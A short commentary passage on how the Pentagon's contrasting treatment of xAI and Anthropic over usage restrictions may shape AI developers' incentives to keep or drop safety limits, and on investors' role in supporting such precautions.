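Other developers could also compare Anthropic's treatment with xAI's. In January the Pentagon welcomed xAI's Grok while regulators were investigating it over sexualised images of children. Less than seven weeks later, the Pentagon expelled Anthropic for refusing to remove two restrictions. A developer that wanted military contracts would learn from this to keep its limits vague or have none.

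A powerful customer may leave a developer over a safety precaution, so a partner's exit doesn't always punish carelessness. Investors who want the developer to keep such precautions should decide in advance how much lost business they will accept, because the developer will need their support when a large customer leaves.
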